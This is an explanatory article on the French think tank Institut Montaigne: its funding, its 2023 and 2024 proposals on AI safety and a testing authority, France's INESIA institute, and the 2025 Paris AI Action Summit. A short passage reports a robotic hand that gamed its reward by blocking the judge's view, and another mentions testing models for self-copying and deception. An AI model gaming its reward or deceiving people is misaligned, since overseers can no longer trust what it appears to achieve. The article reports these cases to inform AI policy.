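# Institut Montaigne and the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

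## Institut Montaigne and the summit it addressed

Institut Montaigne is a French think tank that publishes research and policy proposals on the economy, society, technology and foreign affairs. Member companies provide most of its funding. By early 2025 it had worked on artificial intelligence for several years and had made proposals on AI safety in notes published in April 2023 and January 2024. AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.

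The AI Action Summit was an intergovernmental meeting on AI that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It closed with a declaration, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris statement). President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit was Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive who had worked with Institut Montaigne in 2020.

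### Who runs and pays for the institute

Claude Bébéar, who built up the insurer AXA, founded Institut Montaigne in 2000 with the backing of 16 companies. According to the institute's English-language brochure on its 2023 activity, he believed that public policy should not belong to professional politicians alone and that businesses could contribute by paying for non-partisan analysis. Henri de Castries has chaired the institute, a non-profit association, since 2015. Its board of 14 meets six times a year and oversees the editorial line. Nearly all the board members come from companies, banks and professional firms, and they include the chairmen of Renault, Capgemini and Engie. Marie-Pierre de Bailliencourt, the managing director, leads about 40 full-time staff, and some 30 non-resident experts also write and speak for the institute.

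Institut Montaigne's annual budget is €7 million, all of it private. More than 200 companies contribute, and no company may provide more than 1.2 percent of the total, or €84,000. Fees depend on a company's revenue: €21,000 a year for revenue below €150 million, €37,000 for revenue up to €760 million, and €68,000 above that.

The institute presents this cap as the guarantee of its independence. The cap protects against a single dominant donor, but less well against many donors who want the same thing, and a good number of the institute's donors have a direct stake in AI. Members include Google, Microsoft France, Amazon France, IBM France, SAP and Capgemini, as well as dozens of banks, insurers and manufacturers that buy what those firms sell. OpenAI, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI are not listed as members.

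Members can speak at hearings, sit in working groups and contribute to reports and notes. They can also attend breakfasts with ministers and chief executives, and "small committees" where a few leaders talk with an invited expert. One such committee, on the governance and audit of AI, heard from a partner at the audit firm Mazars (itself a member) and the head of AI evaluation at LNE, the national testing laboratory. Seven standing "watch groups", one of them on the technological future, meet informally and in confidence to choose subjects for detailed study. Much of the institute's work therefore consists of bringing officials, companies and researchers together at public events or closed meetings.

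The institute counted 63 events, 518 experts consulted, 30 studies and reports, and 289 articles on its commentary site for 2023. De Bailliencourt writes in the same brochure's editorial that the institute engaged around 100 member companies that year. That is about half of the companies that pay.

### How a question becomes a publication

The record of who took part in the institute's 2020 report on bias in algorithms is unusually full. The report began with *Algorithms, Data and Bias*, an article on the institute's website by Bouverot and Thierry Delaporte, then a senior executive at Capgemini. They argued that biased algorithms called for public policy and announced a task force that they would chair.

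*Algorithmes* (Perelmuter, 2020) lists the working group's two chairs, four rapporteurs and 14 other members. The 14 included one employee each from Airbus, AXA, Dassault Systèmes, IBM, Microsoft and Uber, as well as academics from Télécom Paris and Sciences Po. The group conducted about 40 interviews. Interviewees included the president of the CNIL (the French data protection authority), a European Commission official, several leading mathematicians and computer scientists, and staff from Google, Cisco and BNP Paribas.

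The 88-page report made eight recommendations. It recommended that developers test algorithms before use, much as drug companies run clinical trials, and that they be allowed to collect sensitive data such as ethnicity solely to measure bias, on a limited sample and after filing an impact assessment with the CNIL. For "high-impact" algorithms, meaning those that can deny people essential services, endanger their safety or restrict their basic rights, it called for transparency about data and aims, a right of appeal, and a state able to audit them. According to the report, none of this required a new law on algorithmic bias. The group included staff from companies that such a law would have bound, but the published record does not show who argued for which position.

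Committees inside and outside the institute review its publications. On release, Institut Montaigne issued a press statement quoting both chairs. The follow-up to a release varies. After a report on employment in Lille, the institute brought together business leaders, regional politicians and the state's high commissioner for employment to discuss it. Proposals from a conference on hydrogen were sent to the public authorities.

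A publication's format determines whose opinion it expresses. The *note d'action*, which the institute calls a "policy paper" in English, makes operational recommendations on one issue to public and private decision-makers. A report covers a subject more broadly, with the aim of finding long-term solutions. The institute calls the recommendations in both "our recommendations", so a reader can fairly treat them as its collective position. Taking part in a working group does not imply endorsing them, however. The bias report states that its opinions do not bind its participants, its interviewees or their employers. Issue papers set out a problem to start a debate, and explainers give background to members.

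Signed commentary appears on Expressions, the institute's platform for current affairs, and expresses the author's own view. Some authors are staff, some are fellows, and others, whom the page labels external contributors, have no post at the institute. An Expressions article about the summit is therefore evidence of what its author thought, and of the institute's position only if a collective publication makes the same point.

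### The people behind its AI work

Milo Rignell led the institute's work on digital policy and emerging technologies from 2022. According to his staff profile, Institut Montaigne's *Milo Rignell*, he studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, co-founded an online education start-up and joined the institute in 2018 as chief of staff to the director. He then became head of innovation, where he tested the institute's proposals in practice. His listed subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, its regulation, and large models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Policymakers usually call these general-purpose models because a single model can perform many tasks and be built into many products.

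By the time of the brochure, which mentions a June 2024 event, Rignell had become a non-resident fellow, still responsible for AI. The permanent staff then included Louise Frion, project manager for new technology, and Tom David, policy officer for technological foresight. Charleyne Biondi and Théophile Lenoir were non-resident fellows on digital policy. Lenoir had run the digital programme in 2020 and was one of the four rapporteurs on algorithmic bias.

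### Earlier ties to Anne Bouverot

Bouverot co-chaired that working group and was also connected to the report through the Abeona Foundation, which studies the effects of AI on society. She co-founded it in 2017, according to the Paris Peace Forum's biography, *Anne Bouverot*. Tanya Perelmuter, the report's lead rapporteur, was another co-founder and the foundation's director of strategy. The report continued the work of a 2019 study by Abeona and Télécom Paris.

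A second joint project followed within weeks. On 2 April 2020, during France's first Covid lockdown, the institute and the online school OpenClassrooms launched Objectif IA, a free AI course lasting under six hours, with the Abeona foundation as partner. The launch statement, Institut Montaigne's *L'IA pour tous, depuis chez soi* (2020), quotes Bouverot as the foundation's president and gives a target of 1 percent of the French population, more than 650,000 people, within the year. Employers had already promised to train 190,000 of their staff. The Académie de Paris, the capital's education authority, later counted 110,000 people who had started the course, 67,000 of whom had finished. The three partners then produced a successor, Destination AI. *Destination AI, a free online course to understand and demystify AI*, published by the trade outlet ActuIA, lists Bouverot as a speaker alongside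 the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell.

Bouverot wrote for Expressions again that year, in June on the course and in September, with Delaporte, on the EU's Digital Services Act. Both articles carry the external-contributor label. So she knew the institute's people and methods well, but the joint work that can be dated is from 2020, years before the summit, and she did it as head of a partner foundation. It is not evidence that the institute had any special say in how she prepared the Paris meeting.

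### The third summit in a series

The British government held the first of these summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, held the next one in February 2026. The French organisers credited the Bletchley Park summit with starting the effort to build a scientific consensus on AI, and they planned a much wider agenda that moved the emphasis from safety to action.

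Bouverot described that agenda to the foreign affairs committee of the French parliament's lower house on 5 February 2025. In the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), she said the aim had been to make the subject more concrete through examples from health, industry, climate and education. She also said there was a "clear" economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three formal goals: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI; AI that does less damage to the environment; and effective and inclusive global governance.

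Preparations for the summit were organized around five themes, each led by an envoy who coordinated a "contact group" of outside participants. The table draws on the official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

| Theme | Envoy | Participants and subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Martin Tisné | More than 200 people; shared data, open models and citizen participation |
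| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Almost 40 representatives of governments, employers, unions and researchers; a network of observatories to track AI's effect on jobs |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Faster adoption of AI, computing infrastructure, copyright and payment for creators |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | More than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies; cybersecurity, malicious use, manipulation of information |
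| Global governance of AI | Henri Verdier | 70 partners, with India as co-chair; how to coordinate existing international initiatives |

Safety, in the sense used at the Bletchley Park summit, fell under trust in AI, one of the Paris summit's five themes. The group working on that theme was also to review the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies had made. Shortly before the summit, France announced INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. It was France's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

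Public-interest AI means data, tools and systems that serve society as shared resources rather than mainly to make a profit. Tisné's theme led to Current AI, a partnership launched at the summit with $400 million in initial commitments. The case for the governance theme was that only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none.

The two-day summit ended an "AI Action Week". Scientists met at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris on 6 and 7 February, and a weekend of public events on culture followed. On 10 February a large forum of governments, companies, researchers and civil society opened at the Grand Palais, and Macron gave a dinner at the Élysée for leaders and a few prominent figures in AI. Heads of state and government held their plenary session the next day, while companies and investors gathered for a "Business Day" at Station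 F, a start-up campus. La French Tech's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) describes the Business Day as an integral part of the official programme.

### How an outside body could take part

The contact groups mattered most to an organisation that wanted to affect the summit's results, because the organisers made them responsible for "jointly building the Summit's outcomes". They met regularly from summer 2024, and their membership was public. A steering committee of states, international institutions and non-government representatives set their general direction. According to the press kit, the groups had more than 700 participants and the committee included some 40 countries and institutions; the Foreign Ministry puts these figures at more than 800 and some 30.

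An organisation could also propose an event for the "Road to the Summit", a series of about 100 meetings around the world. On 4 February, for example, Sorbonne University's AI centre (SCAI) and the association Hub France IA held an evening of talks in Paris, which SCAI's *ELEVATE, on the road to the Summit for Action on AI* announced as part of the summit. The series ended on 11 February with side events across the city, not all of them open to the public. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, advertised both a livestreamed conference and an invitation-only evening on checking the safety of open models. Hosts gained an audience and an official label, but no promise that anything said at their events would reach the negotiators.

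Other channels were narrower. According to the French government's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), research teams and companies could enter the "Convergence IA" challenges from 25 November to 5 December 2024. The challenges were meant to give selected AI projects publicity during the summit. Five bodies, including The Future Society and a Sciences Po research hub, ran a public consultation that drew several thousand contributions. Institut Montaigne was not one of the five, but it had an indirect link to the summit through the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on global governance that it had co-founded. The Forum ran the summit's call for public-interest AI projects, which selected about 50, and co-organised several events between 9 and 11 February, as the Paris Peace Forum's *The Forum's Program* (2025) records.

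Anyone could also write to the organisers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, addressed its recommendations to Macron and Bouverot by name and published them on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Think tanks were also among the guests at the Grand Palais, although Bouverot told the deputies that the building could not hold everyone who wanted to come. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank on digital policy, sent its president there on 10 February, while its general manager went to a side event on AI literacy.

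Renaissance Numérique had doubts about the value of such access. Five days earlier, the think tank had called for civil society groups to be chosen for expert bodies through an open and public process that looked beyond the best-established names. It also wanted the authorities to be required to respond to contributions, since often no mechanism ensured that anyone took them into account.

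## The institute's proposals on AI safety before the summit

Institut Montaigne set out its position on AI safety in two notes d'action, both written by Milo Rignell. In April 2023 it urged France and the EU to specialise in safe AI. In January 2024 it asked the French government to create a public authority that would test advanced models, and to start doing so before France hosted its AI summit. The government announced a body with a similar purpose, INESIA, ten days before the summit opened.

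### The case for specialising in safe AI

Institut Montaigne's *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (2023) opens with the arrival of general-purpose models. Private investment in AI had reached $92 billion in 2022, nearly 20 times the level of a decade earlier. Rignell expected the technology to matter as much to the 21st century as atomic physics had to the 20th, as a source of both wealth and catastrophic risk. He also thought it was easier to misuse than atomic physics, since a terrorist group could use a drug-discovery model to find lethal molecules at far lower cost than converting a uranium enrichment plant to make weapons.

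AI systems can also fail without anyone misusing them. Machine learning finds statistical patterns in examples instead of following written rules, so developers cannot fully predict what a system will do. Rignell borrowed a classification from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, which divides AI safety into three problems:

- Robustness, or whether a system still behaves safely in unfamiliar conditions. A few marks on a stop sign can make a car's vision system miss it.
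- Explainability, or whether people can see why a system behaves as it does. One system for diagnosing skin tumours had learned to look for the ruler that appeared more often in photographs of malignant ones.
- Specification, or whether the goal that designers give a system is the one they mean. In one experiment, a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the human judge, who then rewarded it.

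Rignell argued that larger models would not solve these problems by themselves, citing a 2021 test in which larger language models were no more truthful than smaller ones. That evidence was already getting old, because the models tested came out before ChatGPT.

He did not think that Europe could catch up with the United States and China in every area of AI. In 2021 private investors put $52.9 billion into AI in the United States and $17.2 billion in China, but only $6.4 billion in the EU. He proposed that Europe specialise instead in systems that endanger neither people's physical safety nor their basic rights. He considered this necessary because unsafe systems threatened Europe's security and because AI carries the values of the society that designs it.

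AI safety was an opportunity because unreliability was holding back the use of AI. An aircraft maker cannot put a system in the cockpit without knowing how it will behave, and only 10 to 15 percent of industrial companies had deployed AI at scale. European companies such as Thales, Siemens and Renault knew how to engineer safe machines. The EU's AI Act, then still under negotiation, would oblige suppliers to meet safety requirements and might spread European rules abroad, as the EU's data protection law had done. Many leading researchers also worried about safety and felt that their employers neglected it, so a credible European project might recruit them.

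France had some strengths of its own. The state had put nearly €100 million into a programme on trustworthy AI for critical systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, and the national testing laboratory, LNE, had learned to evaluate AI. French public researchers had helped build Bloom, a large open language model, on a national supercomputer. During its presidency of the Council of the EU, France had also added general-purpose AI to the scope of the draft AI Act.

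This argument is weakest on whether anyone would pay for safety. Rignell conceded that safe models cost more and take longer to develop, which puts them at a disadvantage. He proposed regulation that would bind every competitor, so the commercial case depended on a strict AI Act and on other countries following it. He also expected Europe's shortage of data and computing power to matter less in safe AI than in AI generally, but gave no evidence.

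### How human preferences enter a model

Institut Montaigne described several ways that developers make general-purpose models more useful by training them on what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, the model produces several answers, a worker picks the best one, and training makes similar answers more likely. Anthropic at that time gave its chatbot Claude about ten written principles that shaped its behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a person's goals from the person's actions. Researchers had used this technique to teach a computer to fly a helicopter.

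These methods can give different results because people's choices, actions and principles do not always agree. Rignell compared the problem to voting. German proportional representation and the British first-past-the-post system are both meant to express the will of the voters, but they produce very different parliaments. A developer who picks a training method similarly chooses how to count people's wishes, and AI researchers had so far made that choice with little help from economists, philosophers or psychologists. Rignell considered the subject almost unexplored and thought French researchers could take the lead in it.

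### The ten recommendations of 2023

The first six recommendations concern research and training, and the other four concern regulation.

| | Recommendation | Money and dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call from the highest level of the state to attract leading AI researchers, like Emmanuel Macron's 2017 appeal to climate scientists | No sum |
| 2 | A project to build safe general-purpose systems, with managers free from political interference | €100 million at first, from the state's innovation fund |
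| 3 | A world-class research centre on human preferences | €50 million to €100 million, from a national research programme |
| 4 | A European project on safe AI, with looser state-aid rules, the status of an EU "flagship", or both | About €1 billion for a flagship, over about ten years |
| 5 | Two benchmarks (standard tests), one of general performance and one of trustworthiness | €1 million |
| 6 | A safety module in every publicly funded AI course | No new sum; the national AI strategy already gave training more than €750 million |
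| 7 | Rules for general-purpose systems in the AI Act, and efforts to spread them through the G20 and EU–US talks | No sum |
| 8 | A trial audit of AI systems, without penalties for the companies | Before the AI Act took effect, which Rignell expected during 2025 |
| 9 | A regulatory "sandbox", where companies can test whether new systems comply with the law at limited legal risk | No sum |
| 10 | A database of AI failures, modelled on the reporting of aviation incidents | No sum; French at first, then European |

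The French projects with a stated price would cost between €151 million and €201 million in total. This is a small sum for what Rignell hoped to achieve. He wanted the €100 million project to produce one or two companies able to compete with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, but according to an annex to the same note, Anthropic had raised more than $700 million in less than a year. He expected the project to seek more public, private and philanthropic money, however.

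Institut Montaigne's regulatory proposals were stricter than one might expect from a think tank whose members include Google and Microsoft. Rignell wanted developers to test how many kinds of task their systems could perform, and regulators to have the power to require such tests. Any system found to be general-purpose would have to meet the AI Act's obligations for "high-risk" uses as far as possible, however its buyers planned to use it. He limited these duties to the few truly versatile models, which only the largest companies and laboratories made at the time. He also proposed a G20 agreement, and perhaps later a treaty, to ban AI systems that are not aligned with human interests. The ban would have to wait until experts agreed on what "aligned" means, which he did not try to define.

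Rignell wanted France to build up an industry of AI auditors, and some other members of the institute stood to gain from this. He named Mazars and PwC as examples of such firms, and both are members.

### An authority in time for the summit

In Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), Rignell argued that France needed a public body able to measure the risks of AI because it was about to host talks on them. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries including France had promised to identify those risks and base their policies on them. Leading developers had agreed to let a group of governments, including France's, test new models before release. Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced institutes that could do this work, but France had no equivalent. Rignell expected the Paris summit at the end of 2024 and hoped it might even produce a "Paris Agreement on AI".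 He therefore wanted the government to set up a first version of the body in the first half of that year.

Rignell argued for public testing because companies and countries were racing to build the most powerful systems, and none had an interest in spending time on safety checks unless their rivals did the same. If several governments tested a model before it went on sale, its developer would have a reason to take more care, and a bad result would put pressure on everyone involved. Some developers had begun to write safety policies, but only Anthropic had published a detailed one. Developers also decided for themselves what to put in these policies, which Rignell likened to letting pupils mark their own homework.

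He admitted that nobody yet had a systematic method for judging the risks of a model's dangerous capabilities. Engineers in the car and aerospace industries commonly list every way a product could fail. They score each failure by multiplying ratings for its frequency, its severity and how hard it is to detect, and they must reduce any score above a set limit. This works well for a machine with one clear purpose, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to complete the list, so the new body would have had to invent part of its own method.

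Institut Montaigne proposed to proceed in two stages. The government would immediately create an AI Evaluation Centre inside an existing organisation, and parliament would later turn it into an authority by law. The centre would have three tasks:

- It would test the most advanced models, exchange results with foreign institutes and inform the French security services about threats.
- It would coordinate France's part in writing technical standards, which companies would use to show that they complied with the AI Act.
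- It would help companies to manage risk and comply with the Act, through a sandbox, testing tools and a pool of trusted outside auditors.

The authority would keep these tasks and also regulate, supervising general-purpose systems directly and helping existing regulators with specialised ones. Rignell insisted that it be independent of ministers, rather than attached to the government like the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, because a government that wants its country to lead in AI has a motive to play down the dangers. He pointed to nuclear safety, where an independent regulator with a budget of €68 million drew on a separate research institute with €288 million, although he accepted that the comparison was limited.

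He asked for at least 10 full-time staff to run the sandbox and 40 to 50 to test models. He suggested LNE as the host because it already had about 15 AI evaluation specialists. Researchers from Inria, the national computer science institute, and from the public research bodies CNRS and CEA-List would support them. He gave no total budget, but for comparison he noted that Britain had committed £100 million a year to its institute, and he put LNE's annual budget at €12 million.

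### Objections and replies

One objection to the authority is that it would duplicate other bodies' work. Several French bodies already worked on evaluating AI, and the EU was about to create an AI Office within the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models. Rignell replied that he wanted to bring scattered expertise together, not add another public body. The existing French efforts were fragmented, and none had the people or money to test large models. The AI Act would in any case require every member state to name national regulators. This is a fair answer for France but a less convincing one for the EU, because he did not explain how a French regulator of general-purpose systems would divide the work with the AI Office, beyond exchanging information.

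To limit costs, he proposed using staff the state already employed and suggested that the centre could later charge for its services. Even if LNE had lent its whole team, the centre would still have had 35 to 45 posts to fill.

The AI Act was a burden on start-ups, and Institut Montaigne presented the centre as a way to lighten it. The support programme would pay French AI companies' compliance costs and reduce their risk of breaking the rules. Rignell said openly that this would give them a financial and regulatory advantage over large foreign firms. He also thought good support could attract companies to France, as the financial markets regulator had done in cryptocurrency with a team of only a few people.

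The authority would have advised companies, perhaps charged them, favoured the French ones and regulated them all. He did not address how these roles might conflict, and he took much more care to protect the authority from political pressure than from industry influence. In nuclear safety, his own example, separate organisations handled regulation and technical expertise.

### How INESIA compares

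Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes its mission as uniting national bodies that already specialised in the field. According to LNE (2025), the four bodies are ANSSI, Inria, LNE itself and PEReN, a state team of data scientists that supports digital regulators. The news site Indiplomacy reports that the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the prime minister, leads the institute.

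| | Proposed centre | Proposed authority | INESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | First half of 2024 | Later, after a vote in parliament | 31 January 2025 |
| Form | Part of an existing body, possibly LNE | Independent administrative authority | Grouping of four existing bodies |
| Leadership | LNE could coordinate | Independent of the government | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security |
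| Main partners | LNE, Inria, CNRS, CEA-List, ANSSI | The same, with the existing regulators | ANSSI, Inria, LNE, PEReN |
| Purpose | Test models, coordinate standards, help companies | The same, plus regulation | Evaluate AI, protect national security, build public trust |
| Staff and money | At least 50 to 60 posts; no total budget | Those of the centre | Unclear |
| Power over companies | Access to models by voluntary agreement | Direct supervision of general-purpose systems | Unclear |

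INESIA looks much like the proposed centre, since it also pools existing expertise and three of its four members were in Rignell's plan. It looks much less like the proposed authority, because it sits under the prime minister's services and Rignell had warned against attaching such a body to the government.

INESIA also made a slow start. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, published in November 2025 by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, listed INESIA among the initiatives that the government still had to put into practice. The auditors did most of their work between March and May and held hearings in September, so their judgement covers roughly INESIA's first eight months. It is unclear what INESIA has tested since then.

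No official source is known to credit Institut Montaigne with the idea. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a policy document from the government's Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, calls INESIA a "first in Europe". It could be the first only within the EU, since Britain had set up its institute more than a year earlier. The British and American examples and France's promises at Bletchley Park could well have led the government to create INESIA without a think tank's advice.

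The idea could easily have reached the government, however. The institute thanked Anne Bouverot for her help with both notes, so her contact with it continued after 2020. For the 2024 note, Rignell also consulted the national AI coordinator, an adviser at the Élysée, and Guillaume Poupard and Martin Tisné, who later led the summit's work on trust and on public-interest AI. People close to the summit therefore probably knew of the proposal, but there is no evidence here that they supported it or passed it on.

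### What happens when a new model arrives

Suppose a company planned to release a large general-purpose model in France. Under the 2024 proposal, the evaluation centre would have tested it before release, using the access that developers had promised to governments. It would probably have looked for the abilities that foreign institutes were starting to test for, such as hacking, helping to make chemical or biological weapons, copying itself and deceiving people. The centre would have shared its findings with the security services and partner institutes. It would have had no power to stop the release, so the government would have had to decide whether to intervene. Once created by parliament, the authority would have supervised the model directly, although Rignell did not specify what penalties it could impose. If the company were a French start-up, it would also have received help with its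 paperwork and costs.

Today the French part of this work would fall to INESIA. One of its members, LNE, has worked on evaluating AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotic systems. It is uncertain whether INESIA's members would test the model, and this would probably depend on the developer's cooperation.

The European Commission has firmer powers. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to be open about how they built them. If a model poses "systemic" risks, its developer must also evaluate and manage those risks. As Institut Montaigne explained, this second duty applies mainly to the largest models, those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their access to the EU market. The AI Act also lets it fine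 providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

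## The summit's turn from safety to action, and the institute's response

Governments discussed the dangers of AI at Bletchley Park, but in Paris they talked mostly about how to use it and how to pay for the data centres it needs. Institut Montaigne's only known publication responding to the summit is a March 2025 report on digital infrastructure. In June 2026 the institute published a guide for companies adopting AI.

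### From "safety" to "action"

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. South Korea dropped "safety" from the title in 2024, and France then put "action" in its place. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, took "action" to mean the adoption of AI and described the new name as the clearest sign of a break with the two earlier summits.

The summit still covered safety under its "Trust in AI" theme, and it had a long scientific report on safety to consider, written by a group led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report*, on a United Nations website, calls Bengio's report "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach, which "looked to tools not rules". A former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") as a verdict on Bengio's report.

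### The French case

France had resisted the emphasis on safety well before the summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign policy think tank, observed in July 2024 that France had signed the international declarations on grave threats from AI while playing those threats down. France had also nearly caused the EU's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its rules for powerful models.

The Carnegie Endowment pointed to a report by the French government's AI commission as an insight into French thinking. The commission, co-chaired by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, published 25 recommendations for boosting the French AI sector in March 2024. Bouverot later told the Académie des technologies (2026) that Macron asked her to organise the summit after that report. He therefore chose someone whose latest work was a plan for growth, though she had also spent years on bias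 in algorithms.

News from abroad strengthened the economic argument. When Bouverot appeared before the foreign affairs committee on 5 February 2025, the chair opened by citing two recent events, according to the Assemblée nationale record. President Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in American AI over four years. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek had then presented a model that supposedly matched its American rivals while costing less and using less energy. Stargate suggested that France needed far more money, although DeepSeek's model suggested that a country with less could still compete.

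Macron closed the summit's first day with a speech at the Grand Palais, greeting entrepreneurs and investors alongside ministers and heads of state (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). His best-remembered line, which CSIS also highlighted, was "plug, baby, plug", a reply to Trump's "drill, baby, drill". He meant that France already had plenty of low-carbon nuclear electricity, so companies only had to connect their data centres to it. He also promised to approve data centre projects as urgently as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame.

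This is a good argument for building data centres in France. It does not address the worry that brought governments to Bletchley Park, because clean electricity does not affect whether the models trained with it are dangerous.

Macron also announced a third phase of the national AI strategy at the summit. According to the Cour des comptes (2025), the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, mainly strengthened research. The second, which the government largely carried out from 2023, aimed to spread AI through the economy.

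### The €109 billion

The biggest news came on 9 February, the evening before the summit opened, when Macron told the television channel France 2 that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France "in the coming years". He called this France's equivalent of Stargate, Piquard reported in the Le Monde article *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*. The comparison is fair when adjusted for population, since France has about a fifth as many people as the United States and €109 billion was a little more than a fifth of Stargate's $500 billion. Both sums were promises of mostly private money over several years.

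The French developer Mistral AI was to build one of the data centres, but much of the money was foreign, including €20 billion from the Canadian investment firm Brookfield and €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates. The European Commission added a plan to raise €200 billion for AI across the EU. That figure came up again when the minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, discussed the summit's results at the Assemblée nationale.

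### The institute's answer

Institut Montaigne took up these figures in March 2025. In its *Infrastructures numériques* (2025), a report of more than 300 pages, the managing director, Marie-Pierre de Bailliencourt, contrasted the Trump administration's "shattering" announcements with the summit's "more measured" ones. She thought that both reflected an understanding of how heavily power depends on digital infrastructure, but that France had been slow to decide what it wanted, wavering between giving up technologies, regulating them and trying to control the whole supply chain.

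No event, article or staff interview by the institute about the summit is known from between autumn 2024 and mid-2025. Some may well exist, since the institute publishes signed commentary throughout the year and holds many of its meetings in private, so the lack of known examples does not show what its staff thought. The report lists the institute's other publications on new technology. After the January 2024 note on an AI authority, the list includes a note on health data from February 2024 and one on quantum technology from that October, but nothing more on AI.

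The institute's main criticism of the investment announcements was that money without a plan would not give France control. Institut Montaigne's English summary, *Digital Infrastructures* (2025), called the sums for France and the EU "not enough to guarantee true strategic control". A country can host data centres and still depend on foreign chips, networks and software. The summary also describes the €300 billion as "invested", although investors had so far only promised it.

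The institute proposed that France concentrate on areas where Europe could still lead, rather than chase the United States and China in every field. It favoured above all edge computing, which means processing data close to where people or machines produce it. For example, a distant server would take too long to analyse what is in front of a self-driving car, so a server near a mobile phone mast does it instead. American and Chinese companies already dominated the cloud, but the institute considered edge computing "an open field".

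The evidence for the size of this opportunity is thin. The institute relied on a forecast from the Linux Foundation, an association of software developers and companies, that edge computing could process 75 percent of the world's data and generate four times as much activity as the cloud. The French report traces the forecast to a 2019 speech. The English summary gives the forecast's target date as 2025, the year the institute published the summary, but the institute did not check whether the forecast was coming true.

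The institute had firmer figures to support its case for more computing power. Two public supercomputers, Jupiter in Germany and Alice Recoque in France, were due to raise Europe's share of the world's computing power to 19 percent by 2026. Without further investment, the institute expected it to fall to 5 percent by 2030. European companies also owned just over a tenth as many graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, as American companies. The institute therefore called for six more supercomputers of the same class, each able to perform a billion billion calculations per second.

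Electricity was the other bottleneck. The French grid connects projects in the order they apply, so speculators could reserve capacity they did not mean to use. Permits, environmental approvals and lawsuits could delay a data centre by seven years or more. The institute wanted the state to plan the power supply and make good use of 35 sites the government had prepared for quick construction. Like Macron, it saw French electricity as an advantage, and criticised energy policy for favouring exports over data centres at home.

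The institute was much more critical of regulation than in its earlier notes. In one heading, it called the EU's excessive obligations "veritable self-sabotage" of its companies' competitiveness. It argued that European rules should focus on incentives for good practice instead of putting risks and their control first. The passage is about a directive that makes companies report on their environmental and social impact, not the AI Act. The institute called these reporting duties laudable and proposed rewarding companies that use energy-efficient digital services with lighter paperwork.

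None of the report's nine recommendations concerns testing AI models. Five of them cover sovereign cloud and network services, training, 5G in factories, and the protection of land and undersea cables. Security in this report largely means protection against cyberattacks, including those that use AI, and against dependence on foreign suppliers.

The people involved help explain the choice of subject. The working group's three chairs came from the telecoms operator Orange, the IT services company Kyndryl and the engineering school Télécom Paris. Of the five rapporteurs, three worked for the consultancy BearingPoint, one for the nuclear fuel company Orano and one for the institute. All four companies are members of the institute, and Orange sells the industrial 5G that the report promotes. The reviewers included staff from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although those companies' dominance is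 one of the main things the report criticises.

People with an interest in AI safety also took part. Milo Rignell, who had written both earlier notes and was by then operations director of the French AI company LightOn, was in the working group. Guillaume Poupard, the summit's envoy for trust in AI, and the head of AI evaluation at LNE gave interviews, and Poupard also reviewed the text. The report thus drew on some of the same expertise as the 2024 proposal, but for a different purpose.

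### Two other French think tanks

The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2025) treated the summit mainly as a matter of diplomacy. Its study, published just before the meeting, called the summit an "unprecedented opportunity" for countries to agree on a common vision. Ifri wanted AI governance that was free of bias and respected democratic values and cultural differences. It expected difficulties because countries' approaches to AI were diverging, and it recommended rules flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

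Renaissance Numérique was closer to the institute's earlier interests. On 11 February, the summit's second day, it held a round table on evaluating AI. Its newsletter that week also promoted a recorded discussion on whether AI was an existential threat, in which a speaker from the think tank Institut Sapiens answered "yes and no, but mostly no". These two bodies dealt with international rules and with evaluation, while Institut Montaigne's report dealt with industrial policy.

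### The dispute over the turn

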